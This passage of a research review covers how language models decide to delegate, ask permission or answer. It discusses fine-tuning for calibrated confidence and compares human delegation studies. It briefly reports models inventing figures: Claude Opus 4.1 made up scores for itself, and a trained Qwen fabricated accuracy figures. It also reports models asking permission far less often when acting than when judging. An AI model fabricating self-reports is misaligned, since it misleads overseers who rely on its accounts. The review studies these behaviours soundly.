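Doubt caused most of the switches, and 72% of the open models' switches were from answering to calling the tool. Gemma4-E4B delegated 15% of the MuSiQue problems when uninterrupted, 13% after an interruption expressing confidence and 80% after one expressing doubt. Confidence could not lower the rate much because it was already low.

The most sensitive models have low lifts partly because frequent switching limits how high lift can be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed only 54 of the 250 MuSiQue problems alone, but the added sentences caused 167 switches. If all of these were towards the tool, at most 54 of them, or 32%, could have been well targeted. The actual share was 28.7%, against 24.1% for random switches, so on that assumption the model achieved more than half of the possible lift. Its main fault was following the added sentences far too often,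 which lift alone can't distinguish from having no idea which problems it would fail.

The models may have had reason to respond to the sentence, since it looks like their own conclusion about their work, and a real statement of doubt at that point might well be informative. But if they treated it purely as evidence about the answer, an expert's opinion should carry at least as much weight. Saxena and Upadhyay tried sentences such as "An expert is not confident in this answer." In 16 of the 18 pairings, the first-person sentences had at least as large an effect as the expert ones. For Gemma4-E4B on MuSiQue, sensitivity was 66.5 points with the first-person sentences and 37.2 with the expert ones. A model might distrust an unnamed expert who appears in the middle of its reasoning, but the result also fits a learned habit of checking after admitting doubt.

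Other controls tested the method. Cutting the reasoning and letting the model continue with no added sentence changed the delegation rate by a median of 0.3 points and never by more than 3.6. Ending the reasoning immediately after the added sentence, so that the model couldn't think it over, changed the size of the effect but did not reverse it in any pairing.

A neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at.", usually had little effect too, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's delegation rate on StrategyQA from 77% to 45%, a larger drop than the sentence of confidence caused. That model may tend to stop rather than delegate after any statement that it has reached an answer. Because no sentence is reliably neutral, Saxena and Upadhyay define sensitivity by comparing the sentence of doubt with the sentence of confidence.

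They also repeated the test for three models with random variation in the output. Doubt still led to more delegation than confidence did in all 18 runs. The share of well-targeted switches was much less stable. It varied by 13 to 43 points between runs of the same model on the same task, partly because these runs used only 100 problems. The general finding of large swings and weak selection is therefore better supported than the lift of any one model. The researchers never executed the tool calls, so the lift doesn't measure whether delegating would have produced a right answer.

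### When an agent should ask permission

An agent that knows what to do may still need to hand the decision back because it lacks permission. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 156 short scenarios. Each contains a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The user has no stated accuracy and there is no baseline test, so the benchmark can't show whether models hand over the decisions they would get wrong. But it does separate changes that should affect a decision from those that shouldn't.

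Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one relevant feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail to the trash or deleting it permanently. The 48 pairs vary whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone and whether other people will see the result.

The models responded most strongly to whether the user's instruction covered the action. When it no longer did, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by up to 65. Whether others would see the result had almost no effect on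 either the models or the students.

The results for stakes and reversibility are less reliable, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The models handled some other kinds of new information well. In 12 scenarios where a necessary fact was missing, all ten models requested it in every trial. When models asked simple permission questions during tasks with simulated tools and were told "Yes, go ahead with that action," they acted in 117 of 120 cases. When they had asked about timing, they acted on the same reply in only a third of cases, which is reasonable because a yes doesn't answer that question.

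Agreement with the students' labels was a poor measure of whether a model noticed the relevant features. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases that signal missing information. The rule agreed with the majority label on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing it with the models isn't fair, but it shows how a decision-maker can score well by matching the usual answers while missing the details that should change them.

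### The same decision in five formats

Pochampally also put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five formats that should make no difference: the original list of four responses, the same list in varying order, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question without a list. Compared with the original format, the share of trials in which the model chose to act changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The policy wording caused the largest change for eight of the ten models.

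Random variation accounted for some of the shift between formats, because models that gave inconsistent answers to repeats of the same prompt also tended to shift more. But chance is unlikely to produce a shift of 52.5 points over 240 trials. The policy wording may also have changed what some models treated as permission, in which case the formats weren't fully equivalent for them.

Varying the order of the responses brought every model's choices closer to the students' votes, though the improvement for Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost zero. A model may favour a response because of its place in the list, and varying the order spreads that preference across all four responses. Varying the order would also suit a delegate-or-answer task, where the option to delegate often comes last or has its own letter.

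### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally's most important comparison is between models that judge a proposed action and models that have to do the task. The researcher gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. They no longer saw a proposed action, but they could put a question to the user at any turn. All ten models asked for permission less often than when they were judging. These seven show the range:

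| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The order of the models also changed. Flash-Lite asked most often as a judge, but when acting it asked less often than every model except GPT-OSS-20B. Within each model, however, the more readily it approved an action as a judge, the more likely it was to use the corresponding tool when acting, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75.

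An agent that chooses its own action can ask less often without being reckless. For example, it may have no need to ask if it moves a file to the trash, whereas the judge was shown a permanent deletion. In the scenarios where Pochampally could check the details of the call, models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs, so they often did something else. But when they did use it, they rarely chose a safer version. Two reviewers who examined a sample of these calls estimated that 94% to 96% carried out the intended action.

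The judging prompt may also encourage caution because it includes a question about whether the user has authorised an action and lists asking for permission as a possible response. The acting prompt never mentions permission. Since the two tests also differ in response format and in whether the model must construct the action, Pochampally doesn't attribute the gap to any one cause. The Delegate Game's prompt presents delegation as an option on every question. If being reminded of an option makes models more likely to choose it, an agent without that reminder might delegate less than it does in the game.

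Three of the models also took tests in which a written rule settled whether to act or ask, and they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. The gap between judging and acting therefore doesn't come from a general inability to follow rules about permission. In further cases with clear rules, Pochampally varied whether the model saw a proposed action and how the prompt offered the chance to ask. Neither change had a clear effect, but the models made so few mistakes that an effect would have been hard to detect. The same changes would have to be tried on the ambiguous scenarios, where the gap appeared.

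## Does it matter whether the teammate or the decider is human?

A prompt can attribute the same track record to a doctor or a computer program. If the record contains everything relevant to the teammate's accuracy, the label shouldn't affect the choice, but people often respond to it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost more confidence in it than in a person who made mistakes at the same task, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's advice on several prediction tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation. Language models learn from text by people with each attitude, so they could have picked up either.

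### Models choosing between a human expert and an algorithm

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models in mid-2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in a small and a large version.

They first asked each model how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music, and each had a fitting expert, such as a cardiologist for diagnosing a disease. The prompt gave no information about either party's accuracy. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). Five of them favoured the human on every task. People were less one-sided.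 In an earlier study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, which supplied 26 of the tasks, people trusted the human more on 77% of them.

The wording favored the human because it compared a human expert with a plain "algorithm". Changing "algorithm" to "expert algorithm" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Changing it to "LLM agent" widened the gap, so these language models rated a system of their own kind lower than an unspecified algorithm.

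In the second test, which covered six of the tasks, a model saw ten predictions by each party, along with the actual outcomes, and then bet $100 on one party to get the next prediction right. One party was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and Bo and colleagues varied which was which. The predictions weren't marked right or wrong, so the model had to compare each one with the outcome.

A model that always bet on the better predictor would have chosen the algorithm and the human equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of the prompts on student performance and on whether released prisoners would reoffend. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where they chose it 53% of the time, chose the human 35% of the time, and expressed no preference in the remaining cases.

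To summarise the bets, Bo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which gives the chance of backing the better predictor as 1/(1 + e^−x). For a smaller model shown a better human, x is −0.78, which gives 31%. If the algorithm is better, x rises by 2.04 and the chance becomes 78%. The same calculation for the larger models, and for six newer models that they tested in January 2026, gives:

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
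|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

Poor counting alone can't explain the 31%, because random bets would have been right half the time. The label seems to be responsible. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms and named them A and B, the models as a group had no preference between them. Not every model showed the label effect. GPT-4 Turbo usually backed the better predictor whichever it was, and Llama 3.1 8B chose more or less at random.

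Suppose the human got nine of ten predictions right and the algorithm got five. Someone with no prior opinion of either should put the chance that the human is better at about 97%. Ten predictions are a small sample, so a chooser with good reason to trust algorithms might sensibly discount them. But only a very strong belief in algorithms would justify betting on the algorithm here, and the same models had rated the human as more trustworthy.

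Bo and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between stated and revealed preferences. But the models also saw a record before placing bets, whereas they gave ratings without any evidence. Having the models bet without a record, or give ratings after seeing one, would show which difference reverses the preference. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed two earlier studies of people and didn't design the prompts to be directly comparable.

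The newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) gave the human and the algorithm nearly equal trust ratings on average. Only GPT-5 had a significant gap, which favoured the algorithm. But all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Presumably, larger margins for the human on a few subjective tasks offset small margins for the algorithm on many others. In the bets, the remaining preference for the algorithm was not quite significant (P = 0.06).

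The results for the 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to current models. The newer models' bets may also understate the effect of the label, because it is easy to choose between accuracies of 90% and 50%. The label could still matter if the two accuracies were closer, such as 70% and 60%.

In all these tests, the model chose between two others and had no option to answer the question itself. The tests therefore can't show when a model would keep a question, but they suggest how a label might affect its estimate of a teammate. In the ten-question example, suppose a label leads the model to treat a teammate that is right 60% of the time as if it were right only 45% of the time. The model would keep the three middling questions as well as the four easy ones, and team accuracy would fall from 72% to 69%. It would delegate less but would be just as good at telling which questions it is likely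 to get wrong.

### What people give up to keep control

People who choose between their own answer and a partner's may care about more than which is more likely to be right. In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants were willing to give up some expected earnings to bet on themselves, which the researchers called the control premium. To estimate its size, they found each person's cut-off, which is how far their own chance of being right could fall below their partner's before they switched to the partner. Of 84 participants, 69 made choices that fitted a single cut-off.

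The average cut-off was 3 or 6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers treated people whose choices fitted a range of values. With a $20 prize, the average participant would therefore give up at most $0.62 or $1.19 in expected earnings to keep control, when the average choice was worth about $8. In most choices, people backed the party they thought more likely to be right, so they gave up nothing. Under the stricter calculation, 45 of the 69 people had a cut-off of zero, while 18 gave up expected earnings to keep control and 6 did so to avoid it.

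A control premium lowers the threshold for answering, just as a charge for delegating does. A premium of 3 or 6 percentage points would change nothing in the ten-question example with the 60% teammate, because the nearest questions below the threshold have a p of 0.5. The premium matters only when the decider and the teammate have similar chances of being right. When participants' estimates for themselves and their partner were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, while their estimates implied 53.8%. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always bet on the one they had rated higher.

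The 2014 published version of the study implies a larger role for control than the 34% share in the 2012 working paper. Owens and colleagues report in the published version that people bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, while their beliefs implied 56.4%. By the working paper's method, control would explain 8.5 of the 14.9 percentage points above 50%, or 57% of them.

How the choice is displayed may matter. In the working paper's main conditions, participants saw their own probability estimates when they chose, but not the questions. A separate group, who saw the questions and gave no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% in the main conditions. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing their estimates discouraged people from picking the option they had just rated less likely.

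Participants also knew less about their partner than about themselves, so they might have been avoiding unknown odds. To test this, the researchers gave some groups more information, such as the partner's own confidence and score on an earlier quiz. The average cut-off didn't shrink as people learned more. But in the best-informed group, people bet on themselves only 0.4 points more often than their estimates implied, compared with 4.4 points in the least-informed group. Owens and colleagues attribute this difference to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partner against their own estimates. Some groups had only 20 or so usable cut-offs, too few to show whether people were avoiding unknown odds.

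In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargaining with AI help similarly preferred an AI advisor to an AI delegate with full authority, although using the advisor took more mental effort. Some explained that they still had "full control", while others who rejected AI help wrote that they didn't trust bots. The paper interprets the preference as a control premium, but the comments about bots suggest that algorithm aversion contributed too.

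### People delegating to an AI, and an AI delegating to people

In most work on language models, the AI decides whether to delegate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared AI delegating to humans with humans delegating to AI, and found that delegation helped the team only when the AI delegated. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives the details.

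The task was to sort 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible categories for each. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that gives every category a score. In one group, people could either classify a picture or delegate it to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew. They earned five cents for each right answer from either party, so this was a delegate-or-answer task with a stated accuracy and free delegation. The results were:

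| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Ideal division of the pictures | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate raised their accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They would have done better, reaching 77%, if they had delegated every picture. The AI, by contrast, achieved about three quarters of the improvement over its own accuracy that an ideal division of the pictures would have produced.

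The AI succeeded by comparing p with t. It delegated a picture whenever the score of its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Its scores were well calibrated on average, since they implied 76.9% accuracy and it got 77% right. Any threshold from 0.65 to 0.81 brought the team's accuracy above 84%, so the threshold didn't have to be exact.

The researchers constructed the AI's results afterwards. The people in that group classified all 100 pictures, and the researchers used the rule to determine whether to count the AI's answer or the person's for each picture. They therefore compared people who had to devise their own way of delegating with a program whose designers supplied both a good rule and the teammate's measured accuracy.

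Fügener and colleagues also checked whether the rule works when the AI is less reliable. Blurrier pictures reduced the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right. With a threshold of 0.5, the team still got about 63% right. The AI's scores evidently remained informative on pictures harder than those it was trained on.

A language model may not have such a good confidence signal. In Ackerman's game, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, and nothing required the model to follow them. No published study appears to have repeated either the quiz experiment or this two-way comparison with a language model as the decider. The 87% shows what an AI can achieve with a reliable confidence score and a fixed rule, not how well a language model would delegate to people.

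### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations: people might be poor judges of their own ability, might not know a good rule for delegating, or might not want to delegate. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate unless their certainty was 4, and applied that rule automatically for a third.

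| Group | Pictures delegated | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation, which means that many people had lacked a good rule and were willing to follow one. They gave the AI an extra 21 pictures in every hundred, but the team gained only about two right answers. Even with the rule enforced, the team did not do significantly better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main problem was people's poor knowledge of their own ability, and that aversion to the AI can't explain the results.

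Their evidence comes largely from pictures that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly. Within that set, people were no more certain about the easier pictures than about the harder ones, and no less likely to delegate them. But the AI was right 77% of the time overall. If that figure held for every picture, someone with an average person's chances should have delegated the whole set, and being unable to tell a 30% chance of being right from a 60% chance would not have reduced their accuracy.

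Averages for each picture also hide differences between people. If half the participants recognise a breed of dog, those people may be right to feel certain. In the free-choice group, people got 43% right on the pictures they kept with a certainty of 1, and 87% on those they kept with a certainty of 4. So they had some knowledge of their own ability, though not enough for the rule to produce a clear gain.

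The AI also had trouble with many of the pictures that people found difficult. The figures for the first experiment imply that it was right on only about 64% of the pictures that people working alone got wrong. This limits how much people could gain from delegating, even if they knew exactly which pictures they would get wrong.

Some results suggest that reluctance also played a part. People reported high certainty more readily when the rule was automatic, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have done so to keep pictures from going to the AI. In a later experiment, one group saw the AI's answer and the correct answer after every picture. They delegated 12.4% of the pictures and reached 54.4% accuracy, almost the same as a group without this feedback. They could have reached 77% by delegating everything, and could have used the feedback to see that delegating more would help.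 However, participants in this experiment, run in early 2021, were much less accurate than earlier participants, so some may not have been paying attention.

Other studies support the view that people's main difficulty is judging themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Some first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. The explanation improved their judgement of their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when they learned that the AI reasoned differently from them, which reduced their overconfidence.

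*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking, where people saw the AI's prediction before deciding. They gave these predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Still, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought the AI was more accurate were substantially more likely to delegate to it. The link was strongest for grammar questions and weaker for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot.

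### Telling the reasons apart

Research on how people use automation usually treats reliance as a comparison between confidence in the system and confidence in oneself, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) explains. The control premium adds a preference to that comparison. Let p̂ be a chooser's estimate of its own chance, t̂ its estimate of the teammate's accuracy and k the value it places on answering itself, expressed as a probability. It answers when

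p̂ + k > t̂

Suppose the chooser has a 50% chance of being right and the teammate has a 60% chance, but the chooser keeps the question. It may overrate itself (p̂ = 0.65), underrate the teammate (t̂ = 0.45), or judge both correctly but require a 15-point advantage before delegating (k = 0.15). Varying the teammate's stated accuracy might not distinguish these explanations. If the chooser in the second case always subtracts 15 points from the stated figure, it switches at a stated accuracy of 65% in all three cases.

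Owens and colleagues asked for p̂ and t̂ before the choice, so k is the part of the choice that those estimates don't explain. This method depends on accurate reports, and people's desire for control can inflate their estimates. It would be even less reliable for language models, whose stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. Any error in the reports would look like a preference for or against answering.

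When the chooser picks between two other parties, its own answer isn't an option, so neither p̂ nor k applies. If the label alone changes the choice, it must have changed either the chooser's estimate of one party's accuracy or how much the chooser likes that party. Asking the chooser how accurate it thinks each party is, once it has seen the record, would help to separate the two. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) studied this kind of belief directly in an experiment that showed 900 people sequences of past performance attributed to an AI, to humans or to chance.

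Fügener and colleagues took the choice away from the decider by enforcing a rule based on its reported certainty. If a team does much better under such a rule, the decider must have had useful knowledge of its own ability and failed to act on it. If the team still does badly, poor self-knowledge is a likely cause, unless the decider misreported its certainty or the teammate was weak on the same questions. Researchers can test a language model the same way, using its calibrated token probabilities instead of its reported certainty. The program built by You and colleagues did this, and most of its advantage over the models came from handling the costs properly.

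If a model believes it has a free and perfect expert, like the one Saxena and Upadhyay offered, its t̂ is 1. If it still answers a question it isn't certain about, it must have some other reason to do so. In people, that reason might be the satisfaction of doing something oneself, which the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* measures separately from trust in an AI agent or a human worker. In a language model, it is more likely a habit from training. Such a habit can also favour delegation, since several models delegated far too much in Ackerman's game.

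The reasons models write down are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 made up scores for itself in Ackerman's game. It also once gave a question's need for exact dates as a reason to answer it, though that need is normally a reason for doubt.

An experimenter could test a language model for a control premium by adapting the bets of Bo and colleagues. The experimenter would show the model two records with the same number of right answers, one labelled as its own and the other as another model's. The model would then choose whose answer counts on the next question, without seeing it. Swapping the labels between trials would cancel any preference for one of the records. If the model still favoured whichever record was labelled as its own, asking it separately how accurate each party is would help show whether it overrated itself or simply preferred its own answer to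 count.

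## What training on the choice teaches a model

Without special training, models' decisions to delegate in the Delegate Game were only weakly correlated with their own errors. Training might strengthen that correlation by teaching a model something new about its abilities, or by teaching it to use the uncertainty it already had when deciding. Training can also raise the score without doing either. For example, a model that delegates too little may score higher after learning to delegate more often, even if it gets no better at choosing which questions to delegate.

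*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) shows why a high score can mislead. The researchers asked models questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the best raw alignment of the proprietary models, at 90.71%, but the worst discrimination. The two can diverge because a model that gets 90% of questions right and always claims to know is aligned 90% of the time without knowing anything about itself. The paper therefore also reports a type-2 d′:

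d′ = z(claims to know when right) − z(claims to know when wrong)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Claiming to know the answer more often raises both rates, so it doesn't by itself improve the score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Qwen2.5 3B, which is much worse at answering the questions, scored 1.02 after training, the highest of any model tested. A model would get that score if, for example, it claimed to know the answer to 70% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong. Training improved Qwen's discrimination, but we can't tell from the score whether the information was already in the model.

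### Training on answer-or-delegate labels

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests whether models already have a weak internal measure of uncertainty that training connects to what they report and choose. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks. The first is a version of the Delegate Game. In the second, the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with how widely it spreads its probability over the options when it answers the same question in a separate run.

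The model's stated confidence matched this spread better than chance before any instruction training. Instruction training improved the match, and so did fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

In the transfer test, which is the most informative part, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the Delegate Game using only the labels "answer" and "delegate", and its stated confidence then matched its uncertainty better too. The labels contained no confidence figures, so the model can't have learned from them which number to give. A general habit of delegating more often wouldn't explain the improvement either, because lowering every confidence figure by the same amount doesn't make the figures follow uncertainty more closely. Training on the choice must have changed something that the model also uses when it reports its confidence.

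The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal state. After training, a linear probe could recover more of the direct-answer uncertainty from the state in which the model reports its confidence. The researchers also compared directions, which are patterns of change across the many numbers that make up an internal state. The direction for high reported confidence lined up with the direction for being certain of the answer. When the researchers intervened on the relevant directions, the confidence reports changed but the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same, so the reports didn't change simply because the model got worse at the questions.

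Other work also suggests that, before such training, models already have information about whether their answers are correct. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* reports that linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models, although the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in models with no training on the task, including Llama-3.1-8B, the internal signals for calibration and stated confidence were perpendicular, so moving along one direction leaves the other unchanged. The models therefore seem to have lacked a connection between the two signals that training could supply.

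There is weaker evidence that the trained model monitors its uncertainty about each question. As in the original Delegate Game, it may have learned only that it is unreliable on certain topics. Learning this would also improve its confidence reports and make its uncertainty easier to recover with a probe.

The interventions on Llama-3.1-8B changed what the model reported. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tested delegation itself in a larger model. The researchers identified directions in the model's internal state that were linked to uncertainty when it answered multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to stated confidence and delegation. Pushing the state along these directions changed how the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, so the model probably has other ways to reach the same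 decision.

Such a push resembles the uniform bias μ in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's theorem. If it adds the same amount of doubt on every question, it moves the effective threshold and changes the delegation rate, but it doesn't help the model identify which questions it would get wrong. With Saxena and Upadhyay's inserted sentences, the size of the swing in delegation was almost unrelated to how well the swing matched the models' abilities (a rank correlation of 0.13 across 18 pairings of model and task).

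### Training a model to calculate the cost of acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead supplied the probability and trained a model to use it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, whose best result with prompting alone had been 78.8%, on written calculations. Each calculation converts the accuracy from the decision tree's signal into an error rate and multiplies it by the cost ratio R, which is how many times worse an error is than an escalation. The product is the expected cost of acting, measured in escalations, so the model should escalate if it is above 1. With a 91% signal and R = 10, the product is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, so the model should act. If R rises to 20, the product is 1.8 and the model should escalate.

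The training examples came from the hotel, loan and Wikipedia datasets and used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. The researchers kept the film ratings out of training. The trained model made the right decision in every test on all four datasets, except on hotel bookings when the prompt gave costs in dollars, where it was right 98.3% of the time. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a single case in which the expected cost was exactly 1, where neither choice is better.

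With the signal removed, accuracy fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

A score of 84% may seem to show that the model still knew something about its chances, but it doesn't need to. The invented figures lead to the same decision in nearly every case with a given cost ratio:

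| Cost ratio | Act if accuracy is above | Decision with an invented figure of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Act |
| 4 | 75% | Act |
| 8 | 87.5% | Escalate |
| 10 | 90% | Escalate |
| 20 | 95% | Escalate |
| 50 | 98% | Escalate |

At extreme cost ratios, one decision is best for almost every case, so a model that always assumed 80% accuracy could ignore the booking or loan application and still be right most of the time. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends most on the actual accuracy, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

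Even the perfect scores with the signal don't measure self-knowledge, because the researchers defined the right decision by the decision tree's accuracy for a group of cases, not by whether Qwen's own prediction was correct.

The perfect result on film ratings shows that the calculation doesn't depend on the subject, as expected when the prompt supplies the accuracy. The test used the same six cost ratios as training, so it doesn't show whether the model would handle a ratio of 3 or 100 equally well. Even so, the training is useful because it directly teaches the model to combine a stated accuracy with a cost, which the small models tested by You and colleagues had trouble doing. The model still depends on someone else for the accuracy.

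### What trained confidence follows

A model could supply that figure itself if it learned to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They used LoRA and a probe that turned the model's final internal state into a number from 0 to 1.

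The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared the trained estimates with this true accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is, whether or not the favoured option is right. With M options, it is

consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.97 and each of three others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. If A is correct, its accuracy is 0.97, but if B is correct, its accuracy is 0.01. A model that judged its accuracy by its consistency would be confident in both cases, and would keep the question even with an excellent teammate.

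Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their true accuracy. After training, the probe's estimates reached a correlation of 0.73 on question categories absent from the training set. Part of that gain may come from reading the models' internal state instead of asking them for a percentage, since probes can find information in untrained models that their stated confidence leaves out. Comparing probes on the trained and untrained models would separate the effect of training from that of the probe.

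Whether the estimates followed consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medicine, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was badly overconfident on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option. On four-option arithmetic, its estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

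Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, while training included easy additions and harder multiplications. In the other datasets, the test covered different subjects from the training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic had to judge science or medical questions, their estimates also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

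The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the estimate resembled consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49). The estimate also began to follow consistency earlier in training than accuracy. When the researchers put the probe halfway through the network, the estimate still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. The middle of the network comes well before the final answer probabilities, so the probe can't simply have been reading those off.

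The same training appears to connect the model's existing uncertainty to its estimate and to teach it new facts about itself. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a first-person judgement because it relies on the model's current state. They compare tracking accuracy to the judgement of an outside observer who has seen the model succeed and fail on similar questions. Such learned knowledge could also explain some results in Ackerman's game. A model needs these facts to anticipate errors it makes confidently, but they don't carry over to distant subjects.

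It may be hard to train a model to delegate the questions on which it is confidently wrong. If it has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, its internal state may be the same in both cases. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, without this training, a model's stated confidence matched its choice to answer or opt out better than it matched whether the answer was right. A model could therefore follow its own confidence perfectly when delegating and still answer questions it gets wrong.

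### Transfer between confidence reports and choices

In Llama-3.1-8B, improvement at delegation carried over to confidence reports. But Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found no reliable transfer between two other tasks. In one, a model answers a question and gives a confidence figure, and in the other, it chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. If training connected one general uncertainty signal to everything a model does, improvement on either task should carry over to the other.

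The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on labels derived from the models' own answers. Each model answered every question ten times, with random variation, and the researchers counted how many answers agreed with the most common one. They then replaced this agreement score with the share of answers that were right at that level of agreement. On one set of academic questions, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to a confidence of only 35%. For the comparison task, the label was the question with the higher agreement score.

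Training on confidence figures worked well for questions similar to those used in training. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The initial error was so large partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered the model's average accuracy. On three new datasets, covering common misconceptions, medicine and law, the gains were smaller, and calibration got worse on the misconceptions dataset.

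Averaging GPT-4.1-mini's scores over those three datasets shows how little the tasks helped each other:

| Training | AUROC of confidence figures | Picks the question with more agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Confidence figures | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

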